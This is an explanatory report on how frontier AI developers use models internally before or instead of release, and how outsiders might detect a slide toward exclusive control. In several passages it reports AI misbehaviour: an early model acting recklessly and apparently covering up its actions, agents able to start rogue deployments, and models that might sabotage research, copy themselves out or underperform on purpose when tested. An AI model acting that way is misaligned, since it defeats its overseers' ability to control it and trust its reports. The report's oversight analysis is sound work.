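# The gap between developers' internal use of frontier AI models and outside access to them

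## What internal use of a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them. Most people know the models as products, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool, or an interface (an API) through which other firms' software sends requests. The companies' own staff write code with a new model, run experiments with it and give it whole tasks weeks or months before most customers can, and some models never go on general sale. In an early example, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety research group Apollo Research.

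Internal use of a frontier model, usually called internal deployment, is its use for real work inside the company that built it, whether by staff or by automated systems. This includes letting a new model repair the company's software, but not running a benchmark on the model. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, so that it ends on release day. The wider definition is more useful because, even after release, staff can use a model in versions and for jobs that are unavailable to customers. External access is any use by people outside the company, from general release to access for a short list of approved partners. The internal lead is how far the best model in use inside a company is ahead of the best one outsiders can use, either in time or in measured capability. Anthropic, for instance,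 tracks its models' capability with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

### One model's route out of the company

A system card is a developer's report on a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into software, describes in unusual detail how a model moves from training towards outside use.

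During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, which staff may use before any release. Anthropic also kept a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. It had none of the safeguards that restrict what a user can get from a model: trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account limits. Companies normally keep such versions internal, but testers need them because a model's refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show whether it could answer. The experts who judged how far Mythos Preview could help someone make a biological weapon used a helpful-only snapshot.

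On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released an early version of the model to its staff for widespread use, after 24 hours of checks of a kind it had never required before. Early signs in training had suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel while the model was kept out of agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer instead of only answering. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

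Anthropic says in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that its staff used the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases an early version seemed to cover up what it had done.

Outside testers get shorter and more limited access than the developer's staff. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control. The terms of access are clearer for later Mythos models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning, but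 it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could see much more.

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general release. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. A small number of organisations that maintain important software got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work and with real-time filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. Anthropic applied the filters under its safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. It states in a footnote that the decision against general release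 did not stem from that policy's requirements, so the company could have decided differently.

Mythos Preview did not reach the last stage, but its successor did. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Fable's extra filters, which react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI development. When a filter reacts in the chat apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice; the API refuses the request by default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters react in under 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, went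 to the Glasswing partners.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, three days after the launch, following a US government export-control directive. Later releases came in the same two configurations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only vetted individuals and organisations can have direct access to Mythos. The 5.2 models in November came with expanded verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply.

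### Why developers go first

Outsiders should welcome some of the reasons for using a model internally before release. Staff use finds bugs that planned tests miss, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found problems in its own safety processes only after using that model internally. Safety teams can also work with a model while it is kept internal. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and kept it internal for over a year, using the prototype for safety research and to design safeguards. Stix and colleagues commend this caution. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) suggest that cybersecurity firms use the time before release to patch weaknesses before attackers can reach comparable models. Project Glasswing does roughly this.

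Internal use may also make developers more productive. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports internal figures that Anthropic published in 2026, including that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code in the second quarter as they once had. It is unclear how much of that increase is a real gain in productivity, since more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a more concrete example, reporting that before release the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

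A company that sells a tool that speeds up research also sells it to its rivals. Delaney and Acharya ask why any company would do that, and they point to a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and keeps for its own engineers. At least one company, Safe Superintelligence, appears to have built its whole plan around keeping its models in-house. It has announced a single product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that every model leading up to it will very likely stay internal.

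The testing motive lasts only until the tests are done, but the competitive motive gets stronger as models get better at research. Some people therefore fear that a long enough lead could end in exclusive control, where one company or a few people within it hold decisive AI capability that nobody else can use or check.

### Three kinds of privilege

Stix and colleagues divide the insiders' advantage into what the system can do, who may use it, and what it is used for. They had little public evidence in April 2025 and admit that much of their account is speculative.

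Privilege in capabilities comes from differences between the internal system and the one customers use. An internal tool built on a helpful-only model may give an employee a dangerous chemical recipe that a customer would be refused. Permissions matter as much as refusals. A customer's coding agent works on the customer's files, while an agent inside the company may be able to read and change the code that trains the next model and put those changes into effect, possibly faster than any human reviewer can follow. Anthropic has acknowledged giving Mythos Preview more permissions and less supervision than earlier models, which is evidence, a year on, that at least this part of the speculation was sound.

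Privileged access means being allowed to use a system before outsiders can. The whole company may have it, or only selected teams or a few senior people. For example, a chief executive might work with a new model that most employees have not heard of. Limiting access to fewer people reduces the chance of casual misuse, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice deliberate misuse. Privileged access also includes control over the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An employee who could rewrite it might tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest. AI systems can also use an internal model, and Stix and colleagues allow for a case in which AI systems are its only users.

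Privileged application is how insiders use their access. It ranges from getting help with a query, to having the model take over part of a project, to having it work as a virtual employee that makes its own decisions on a whole project. The authors worry most about a company using its best model to design and test the next one. This is capabilities research, which is intended to make future models more capable. If AI systems came to build more capable successors, which then did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's view in 2026 is that a system that designs its own successor fully autonomously does not yet exist but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

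### Earlier, freer, or for other purposes

People who complain that "insiders have something the public doesn't" may mean that insiders get a model earlier, get it with fewer safeguards, or are allowed to use it for purposes closed to everyone else. These advantages usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can exist alone. If a company gives staff a finished model a week before release, with every filter the public will face, their only advantage is early access. Insiders who use a helpful-only copy of a model that has been on sale for a year have fewer safeguards but no head start. If a product reaches everyone on the same day, under terms that forbid customers to build competing models with it, only the permitted purposes differ.

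The launch of Fable 5 on June 9 ended Anthropic's advantage in time for that model, because the public got access to the same weights. The differences in safeguards and purpose remained. Fable carries filters that Mythos lacks, and neither release included the helpful-only version. Requests about building pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for large training runs, or the design of AI chips trigger Fable's filter on frontier AI development. A company like Anthropic does this kind of work to make its next model. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. It also expects the filter not to affect the vast majority of AI research. This safety reason may well be sincere, but the filter still leaves Anthropic able to use its model for work that its customers cannot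 use it for.

Anyone who counts only the days between internal use and release therefore misses much of what insiders have. Some differences between internal and outside access are justified, though. The biologists testing for weapons knowledge needed a model without refusals, and a few dozen known people under supervision pose less risk than the general public.

### What testing before release misses

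AI companies and outside evaluators long concentrated their safety checks on the period just before public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against relying on this approach. Cars and toys are tested before sale because they mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights. Employees may secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model, working as an agent, may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research or copy itself to outside hardware, and some of this could happen during training. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use, because a company can switch off an API or tell staff to stop using a model, but the weights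 still exist and can be stolen.

METR considered release testing probably necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, monitor use inside the company, and publish how they make these decisions, with stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Anthropic's 24-hour review, thirteen months later, met part of the first demand. It came before widespread internal use, but it examined the model's behaviour, whereas METR had asked about its capabilities. The review missed the worst behaviour, which monitoring caught, and this is a fair argument for monitoring, METR's other demand. METR has since assessed the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly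 had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which run outside the company's control, but not to make them highly robust. The overall conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Outsiders have only published rules, a few dates and some partly redacted assessments. They must use these to work out whether the limits a developer places on everyone else also apply to its own staff, executives and automated systems, and whether a growing internal lead points towards exclusive control.

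## Deciding what would count as a warning sign

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a model to themselves for a while, and most of those reasons can also make an internal lead grow. Before treating a growing lead as a warning sign, an observer needs to know how it could turn into exclusive control and how likely it would be to grow for those ordinary reasons alone.

### From exclusive access to power

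Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work through the first of these questions in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They say this is far beyond the systems of April 2025, when they were writing.

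The paper argues that if everyone had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over, because other groups with the same tools could stop it. The danger comes when a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, and the paper predicts that such gaps will appear both between companies and within them.

Fewer companies may remain at the frontier. Training costs are rising, and the report cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first company whose AI can do AI research might pull away from the others. A government might also merge the leading efforts into one national project to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A company that got far enough ahead could protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or even sabotaging those competitors. It would probably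 hold back its most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons and release the rest late. Once progress sped up, a delay of a few months could leave public models far less capable than internal ones.

Forethought worries more about concentration within a company. In 2025 many employees could use the strongest models because they needed them for their work. As models become more dangerous, companies are likely to limit which staff can use them, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access in the name of productivity or of reducing legal liability, and a head of state could do so in the name of national security. Employees would struggle to refuse either. Automation would then remove most researchers' reason for having access, and might leave only senior leaders with it. Those leaders could hide what their models could do. When Forethought's report came out, no rule required companies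 to disclose this publicly, and a model secretly loyal to its owners could deliberately underperform when outsiders tested it.

In the last step, the group uses its access to gain power. It could hack into a state's automated forces, get superhuman advice on an otherwise conventional political takeover, or develop weapons without human workers who might report it. It might not need much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson explains that a leader who tries to escape checks and balances usually faces a long struggle with opponents, and would have a big strategic advantage with powerful AI that the opponents could not get. Most of that advantage disappears if the opponents can rent an equally good model.

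Nobody has tested that last step, and it depends on capabilities in persuasion and weapons design that may arrive late or never. The earlier steps are about who can use which model, and outsiders can start checking that now.

Stix and colleagues describe a similar outcome that nobody has to plot. In their scenario, recursive self-improvement inside a company turns into an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress. Nearly all of the gains could come from better software, so outsiders watching for new data centres or large chip purchases would see nothing unusual. The company now has an AI workforce that moves faster than regulators or unions can respond and could outcompete human firms in almost any industry. Governments might come to depend on its systems for critical strategic work, which would give the company political power.

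They also describe a deliberate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model, perhaps because the company fears leaks. The group starts with harmless uses and drifts into using the model for its own ends. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires other people's help and leaves a paper trail, but this might do neither.

If control can come about gradually, without anyone intending it, an observer who looks only for bad intentions may miss it. It is more useful to ask who can use the best model, what they can use it for, and who else can check.

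### Why the lead might warn early

People at a company can use a better model against others only after the company has that model. The main reason to track the company's internal lead is that it can grow for months before anyone misuses it.

A developer's lead in one area can also help it take the lead in another. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with invented school grades. Google DeepMind's model gets an A for scientific research and a B- for coding. Anthropic's model gets an A- for coding, and Anthropic uses it to build a model that gets an A+ for scientific research. DeepMind can't do the same without access to Anthropic's coding model. The essay mentions that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in August 2025 because OpenAI's staff were using its coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

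A company's lead compounds only if insiders use the leading model for capabilities research and it helps them. It apparently does help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October assessment as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. A company that kept its best model unreleased and hardly used it would also have a lead, but that lead wouldn't compound.

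### Patel's forecast

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects the leading company to stop releasing anything close to what it uses itself. He argues for a rule that would let companies use a model to build its successor only if they release it, but his forecast can be judged separately from that proposal.

His case is about incentives. Releasing a model takes a lot of tedious work, which takes effort away from building the next one. The company has to build filters and user interfaces, secure the model on its cloud partners' machines, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for jobs its own researchers don't care about, such as designing slides. Release may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from end to end. If every new model visibly threatens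 another group of workers, a company may prefer to improve its models without releasing them, to avoid angering the public and the government.

Meanwhile, the rewards of releasing models fall. Getting to superintelligence first would be worth far more to a company than extra sales of today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) praises a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use makes up roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that AI companies like this are really research companies that happen to serve customers, and that eventually they won't need to.

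The numbers aren't enough to support his conclusion. They come from an investor, and the internal share can rise even as outside sales grow. Those sales still help pay for the research. In a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, a summer 2026 essay about outside researchers' access to the best models, one reader asks how companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better ones. The author replies that they might sell existing models to more people, show the new ones privately to investors, or get money from the government. Even so, the author gives only about a 10% chance that the models of that summer would be the last on wide release. Anthropic has since put Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on general sale.

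The shift Patel predicts has not happened yet, but he is mostly talking about a later stage, when models do far more of the research. If he is right, the time between internal use and release should get longer, starting at the leading company. This is because a company in second place has less to gain from secrecy and needs customers more.

### Ordinary reasons for a lead

Every product starts inside the company that makes it. A carmaker, for example, drives next year's model before anyone can buy it. An AI developer's internal lead is therefore not a warning sign by itself. Only changes in the lead, and whatever accompanies them, can count as evidence of a problem.

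Patel's essay already gives several of the ordinary explanations. His list of chores explains well why an **unfinished product** stays inside the company, whether or not anyone wants to hoard it. Engineers who know a model's faults can find it very useful well before it is ready for outside users.

**The cost of serving a model** can also limit outside access. Companies have a limited number of chips, and those used to serve customers can't be used for experiments. *Model access for third-parties* expects frontier models to get more expensive for this reason, but ranks price and usage limits only fourth among five causes of unequal access, behind non-release, delay and safeguards. Its author thinks that outside safety groups could raise the money to pay for access if companies sold it to them without a markup. Another commenter suggests that customers might keep getting better and cheaper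 models trained from the largest one, but never get the largest one itself.

**Misuse risk** is the explanation companies give most often, and there is evidence that insiders believe it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees who knew what release would involve feared that executives would put profit before safety. These employees worry that the companies will release too much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is a pretext for hoarding models.

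However, a sincere worry can produce the same lead as an insincere one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Matthew Petti, writing in Reason in September 2026, accuses the AI safety movement of pushing to keep the technology with "an unaccountable monopoly". His accusation doesn't depend on anyone lying, because he thinks the people involved hold their beliefs with almost religious conviction.

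*Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay by someone who shares the safety movement's concerns, weighs the trade-off more carefully. It argues that delaying release reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over the following one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run, because fewer defenders get to use the models and society has less time to adapt. But release also helps other developers speed up their own research, which the essay considers plausibly the biggest drawback. It tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

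Government orders can also create a lead that the company never wanted. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after an export-control directive, and *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Finally, the lead can grow because **progress speeds up while the release delay stays the same**. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and imagine AI assistance raising that to nine times. If the company always releases after three months, insiders' algorithms are about 1.3 times as efficient as outsiders' in the first case (the fourth root of 3) and about 1.7 times in the second (the fourth root of 9).

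The effect can become extreme if progress accelerates. *Model access for third-parties* cites a forecast in which the best internal model in June 2028 speeds up software research by a factor of 2.8, and a model three months older by a factor of about 2. By May 2029, the best internal model speeds it up by a factor of 1,700, and a model three months older by a factor of 84. The author expects these numbers to overstate the difference, since most outsiders will work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software.

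If this explanation is right, the company hasn't changed its behaviour, but its lead could still be harmful. If progress became fast enough, even a constant delay could give a company a decisive advantage.

Each explanation predicts something different apart from the lead:

| If the lead comes from | an observer should expect to see |
|---|---|
| An unfinished product | Outside testers get previews, and release follows once the company has fixed known faults |
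| The cost of serving the model | High prices, usage limits or a smaller version; rationing for staff too; shorter delays as new chips arrive |
| Misuse risk | Limits that match the dangerous subjects; access for vetted defenders; tighter rules for insiders as well |
| Government orders | A delay that starts and ends with the order |
| Faster progress over a constant delay | The same number of days but a larger difference in capability, at rival companies too |
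| Falling rewards from release | Longer delays, first at the leading company, and computing power moving from customers to research |
| A move towards exclusive control | Fewer people with access inside the company as well as outside; leaders exempt from the rules; less outside checking; delays that outlast their stated reason |

The incentives Patel describes could lead a company towards exclusive control, and a real misuse risk could at the same time give it a respectable reason for seeking that control.

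### Do rivals solve the problem?

If three companies have unreleased models of about the same strength, none of them has exclusive control. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects strong competition and thinks it would make a little extra intelligence much less valuable, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones.

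This is a good reply to the argument about concentration between companies. The internal lead already partly reflects it, since the lead shrinks when a rival releases a strong model. But the lead doesn't account for rivals' unreleased models, so an observer who knows about them should worry less about a single company than the lead alone would suggest.

Competition does much less to limit concentration within a company. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading developer but still serious with several, because executives or senior officials could exploit their position at any one of them. Three companies could compete with each other while each allowed only its chief executive to direct its best models, leaving everyone else without access.

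### How much a growing lead should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives how much a sign should change the odds that a suspicion is true. The odds after seeing the sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely the sign is if the suspicion is true as if it is false. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that one in ten companies with a large internal lead is moving towards exclusive control, and the other nine have ordinary reasons for their lead. Suppose also that the lead grows in 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second. A growing lead is then 1.5 times as likely when a company is moving towards exclusive control, so observing one raises the odds of such a move from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the probability from 10% to about 14%.

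Next the observer learns that the company's executives use the best model without the monitoring that applies to other staff. Suppose this is true of 50% of companies moving towards exclusive control and 10% of the others, and is independent of the first sign. The second sign is then 5 times as likely at a company moving towards exclusive control, so the odds become 7.5 to 9, a probability of about 45%.

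| Evidence so far (all numbers invented) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The lead grows (1.5 times likelier) | 1.5 to 9 | about 14% |
| Executives also escape monitoring (5 times likelier) | 7.5 to 9 | about 45% |

A growing lead nearly always appears when a company is moving towards exclusive control, but it is weak evidence of such a move because it often appears without one, for most of the reasons in the previous table. It would take about four independent signs of this strength to match the sign about executives.

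A lead that *fails* to grow is more informative. On the same invented numbers, that happens in 10% of the worrying cases and 40% of the ordinary ones, so seeing it lowers the odds of a worrying case from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability of less than 3%. Watching the lead may therefore be better for ruling out exclusive control than for detecting it.

It matters a lot whether the signs are independent. Growth of the lead in months and growth on a capability index are largely two measurements of one fact, so an observer who multiplies by 1.5 twice and arrives at 20% has counted much of the same evidence twice. Similarly, if a company responds to a theft by cutting both staff access and outside testing, the observer has seen one decision with two effects.

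The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, and people will reasonably disagree about them. Someone who starts at 1 to 99 ends up at only about 7% after both signs. The probability at which an observer should act depends on the action. A 14% chance is far too low to justify accusing a company of anything, but it may be plenty to justify asking who has access to its best model, because asking takes little effort.

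### Better signs

A warning sign is stronger evidence when the ordinary explanations for the access gap would make it unlikely. Unmonitored access for executives is a good example, because the risk of misuse is a reason to let fewer people use a dangerous model, but not to stop recording what the most powerful of them do with it.

A delay that outlasts its stated reason can also be a warning sign. If a company says it is waiting for better filters, more chips or a government's permission, then gets what it was waiting for and still doesn't release the model, that reason no longer explains the delay. The company may have other reasons, so observers should check whether it gives a new one and whether that one can also be tested against later events.

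Refusing access can also be a warning sign, depending on who is refused. The cost of serving a model doesn't explain turning away customers who would pay the full price, and misuse risk doesn't easily explain refusing known researchers who want help with a harmless subject. Fear of helping competitors might explain either refusal, so a refusal is a stronger warning sign when the people refused are not competitors.

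Secrecy is harder to interpret as a warning sign. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company with rivals would want to hide such information, whether or not it was heading for exclusive control, so the redactions are weak evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Protecting trade secrets does not require a developer to withdraw that right, or to cut evaluators' access as its models become more capable, so either step would be stronger evidence.

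A shift of computing power towards a company's own work is an ambiguous warning sign. It is consistent with Patel's forecast, but it could also mean that the company has just started a large training run.

The better signs are mostly harder to see. Outsiders can estimate a lead from release dates and published scores, but they usually learn about executives' access only if someone inside tells them. If nobody has been able to check for the better signs, not seeing them is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and a growing lead is then a reason to investigate.

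## Comparing the rules for insiders with the rules for outsiders

An investigation can start with public documents. AI companies describe the limits on their customers in some detail but say much less about the limits on their own staff. Most of the work is checking whether each external rule has an internal counterpart.

### How to make the comparison

The comparison starts with a list of every limit that a customer meets, such as filters, forbidden uses, identity checks and waiting. The list pairs each limit with the harm it prevents and whatever the company does to stop its own employees from causing the same harm. The internal limit may look quite different. A customer who asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen runs into a filter, whereas an employee might need a colleague's approval and leave a record that someone reviews. If the documents contain no counterpart, the entry is "not stated",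 because the company may have a rule that it hasn't published.

Then ask four questions about each internal limit:

1. Whom does it cover? "Staff" may or may not include contractors, directors and the chief executive.
2. Who can grant exceptions, and can they grant one to themselves?
3. Who finds out about an exception or a breach, and do any of those people not report to the person responsible?
4. What happens after a breach? A customer can lose an account, but it is often unclear what an insider can lose.

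The answers can differ a lot within one company, so an observer should ask them separately for four groups.

Ordinary staff use a model through the company's normal tools, and the main questions are whether those tools have filters and whether anyone reviews the records. Some researchers can also switch safeguards off or use a helpful-only model. For them, it matters who approved that access and when it expires.

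Executives may have no special access formally, but they can give orders to people who do. It then matters whether everyone who could refuse those orders depends on the executives for a job. AI agents that run unattended are easy to overlook because companies write most rules for "users" or "employees". An agent can work for hours with a staff member's permissions and start other agents, so someone should be answerable for what it does and able to stop it.

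### What the safety frameworks cover

This comparison depends on whether a safety framework's protections begin when the company starts using a model or only when it releases the model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first of these if it can help people with basic training make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare specialists needed to invent new ones. At both, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a convincing case that people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. This doesn't cover an employee who uses a model through an internal tool, because the employee is neither using a product nor stealing weights.

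Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

The last threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also count it as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research were plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, they would multiply it by 81. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in October would put the company at or near this threshold, but Anthropic itself decides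 whether it has crossed.

The policy deals directly with malicious insiders only at this threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even employees with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, and controls or monitoring to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it.

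This is a strong rule, but Anthropic lists it among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, but the plan doesn't mention the chief executive.

The recommendation becomes a commitment if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed. This trigger is sensible because exclusive control is most dangerous in that situation. But Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are keeping internal, and it admits that it often won't have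 enough information to tell whether these conditions are met.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones, including at least any it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A model's ability to help with biological weapons can trigger an extra analysis when Anthropic releases the model, but not when only Anthropic's staff use it.

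Much of this is new. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, the day its staff got Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced that commitment with the split between its own plans and its recommendations for everyone. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now covers internal models and malicious insiders in more detail, but Anthropic makes fewer unconditional promises.

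In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to protect model weights from theft, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but that commitment doesn't by itself bring those insiders back into scope.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

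On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and tightened the isolation of its research systems. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored. Astra later became OpenAI's first released model at the Critical level, according to the company's *Safety overview*.

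By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employees and another before its public release. Before employees get it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.

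The rules for insiders are mainly about what a model might do on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and monitoring under internal deployment, and protection against misuse under external deployment. OpenAI also describes two ways Astra could cause cyber harm, malicious users and misaligned actions by the model, and singles out the misaligned actions as a danger inside the company too. But an employee can also be a malicious user. Monitors that look for data theft or destructive behaviour might catch a rogue engineer, but they seem less likely to flag an executive asking how to outmanoeuvre the board.

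Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. When the company introduced that version in September 2025, it extended its safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the machine learning research levels. Anthropic similarly applies its rules to internal use when a model is capable enough at research, but mostly not when it can help with weapons. Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework may differ.

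Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. A promise to stop training does not settle who may use the model that already exists, so the similar counts do not mean that the policies treat insiders and outsiders nearly equally.

### What companies said when asked

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies about internal deployment directly in a survey for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. One question was what level of safety testing a company requires before broad internal deployment of a frontier model. It offered five answers:

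- no formal risk management requirements
- formal requirements that are less strict than for external deployment, covering situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), AI research and cyber offence
- the same formal requirements as for external deployment, covering situational awareness, scheming and cyber offence
- the same risk management effort for internal and external deployment
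- other

OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models. It added that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Another company chose the answer that it had no formal requirements. A third said it made the same effort for internal and external deployment.

OpenAI's expectation didn't hold up well. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after it determined that Astra might be Critical, it still described revising its framework as future work. It had tightened its internal rules by then, but it did so in response to events.

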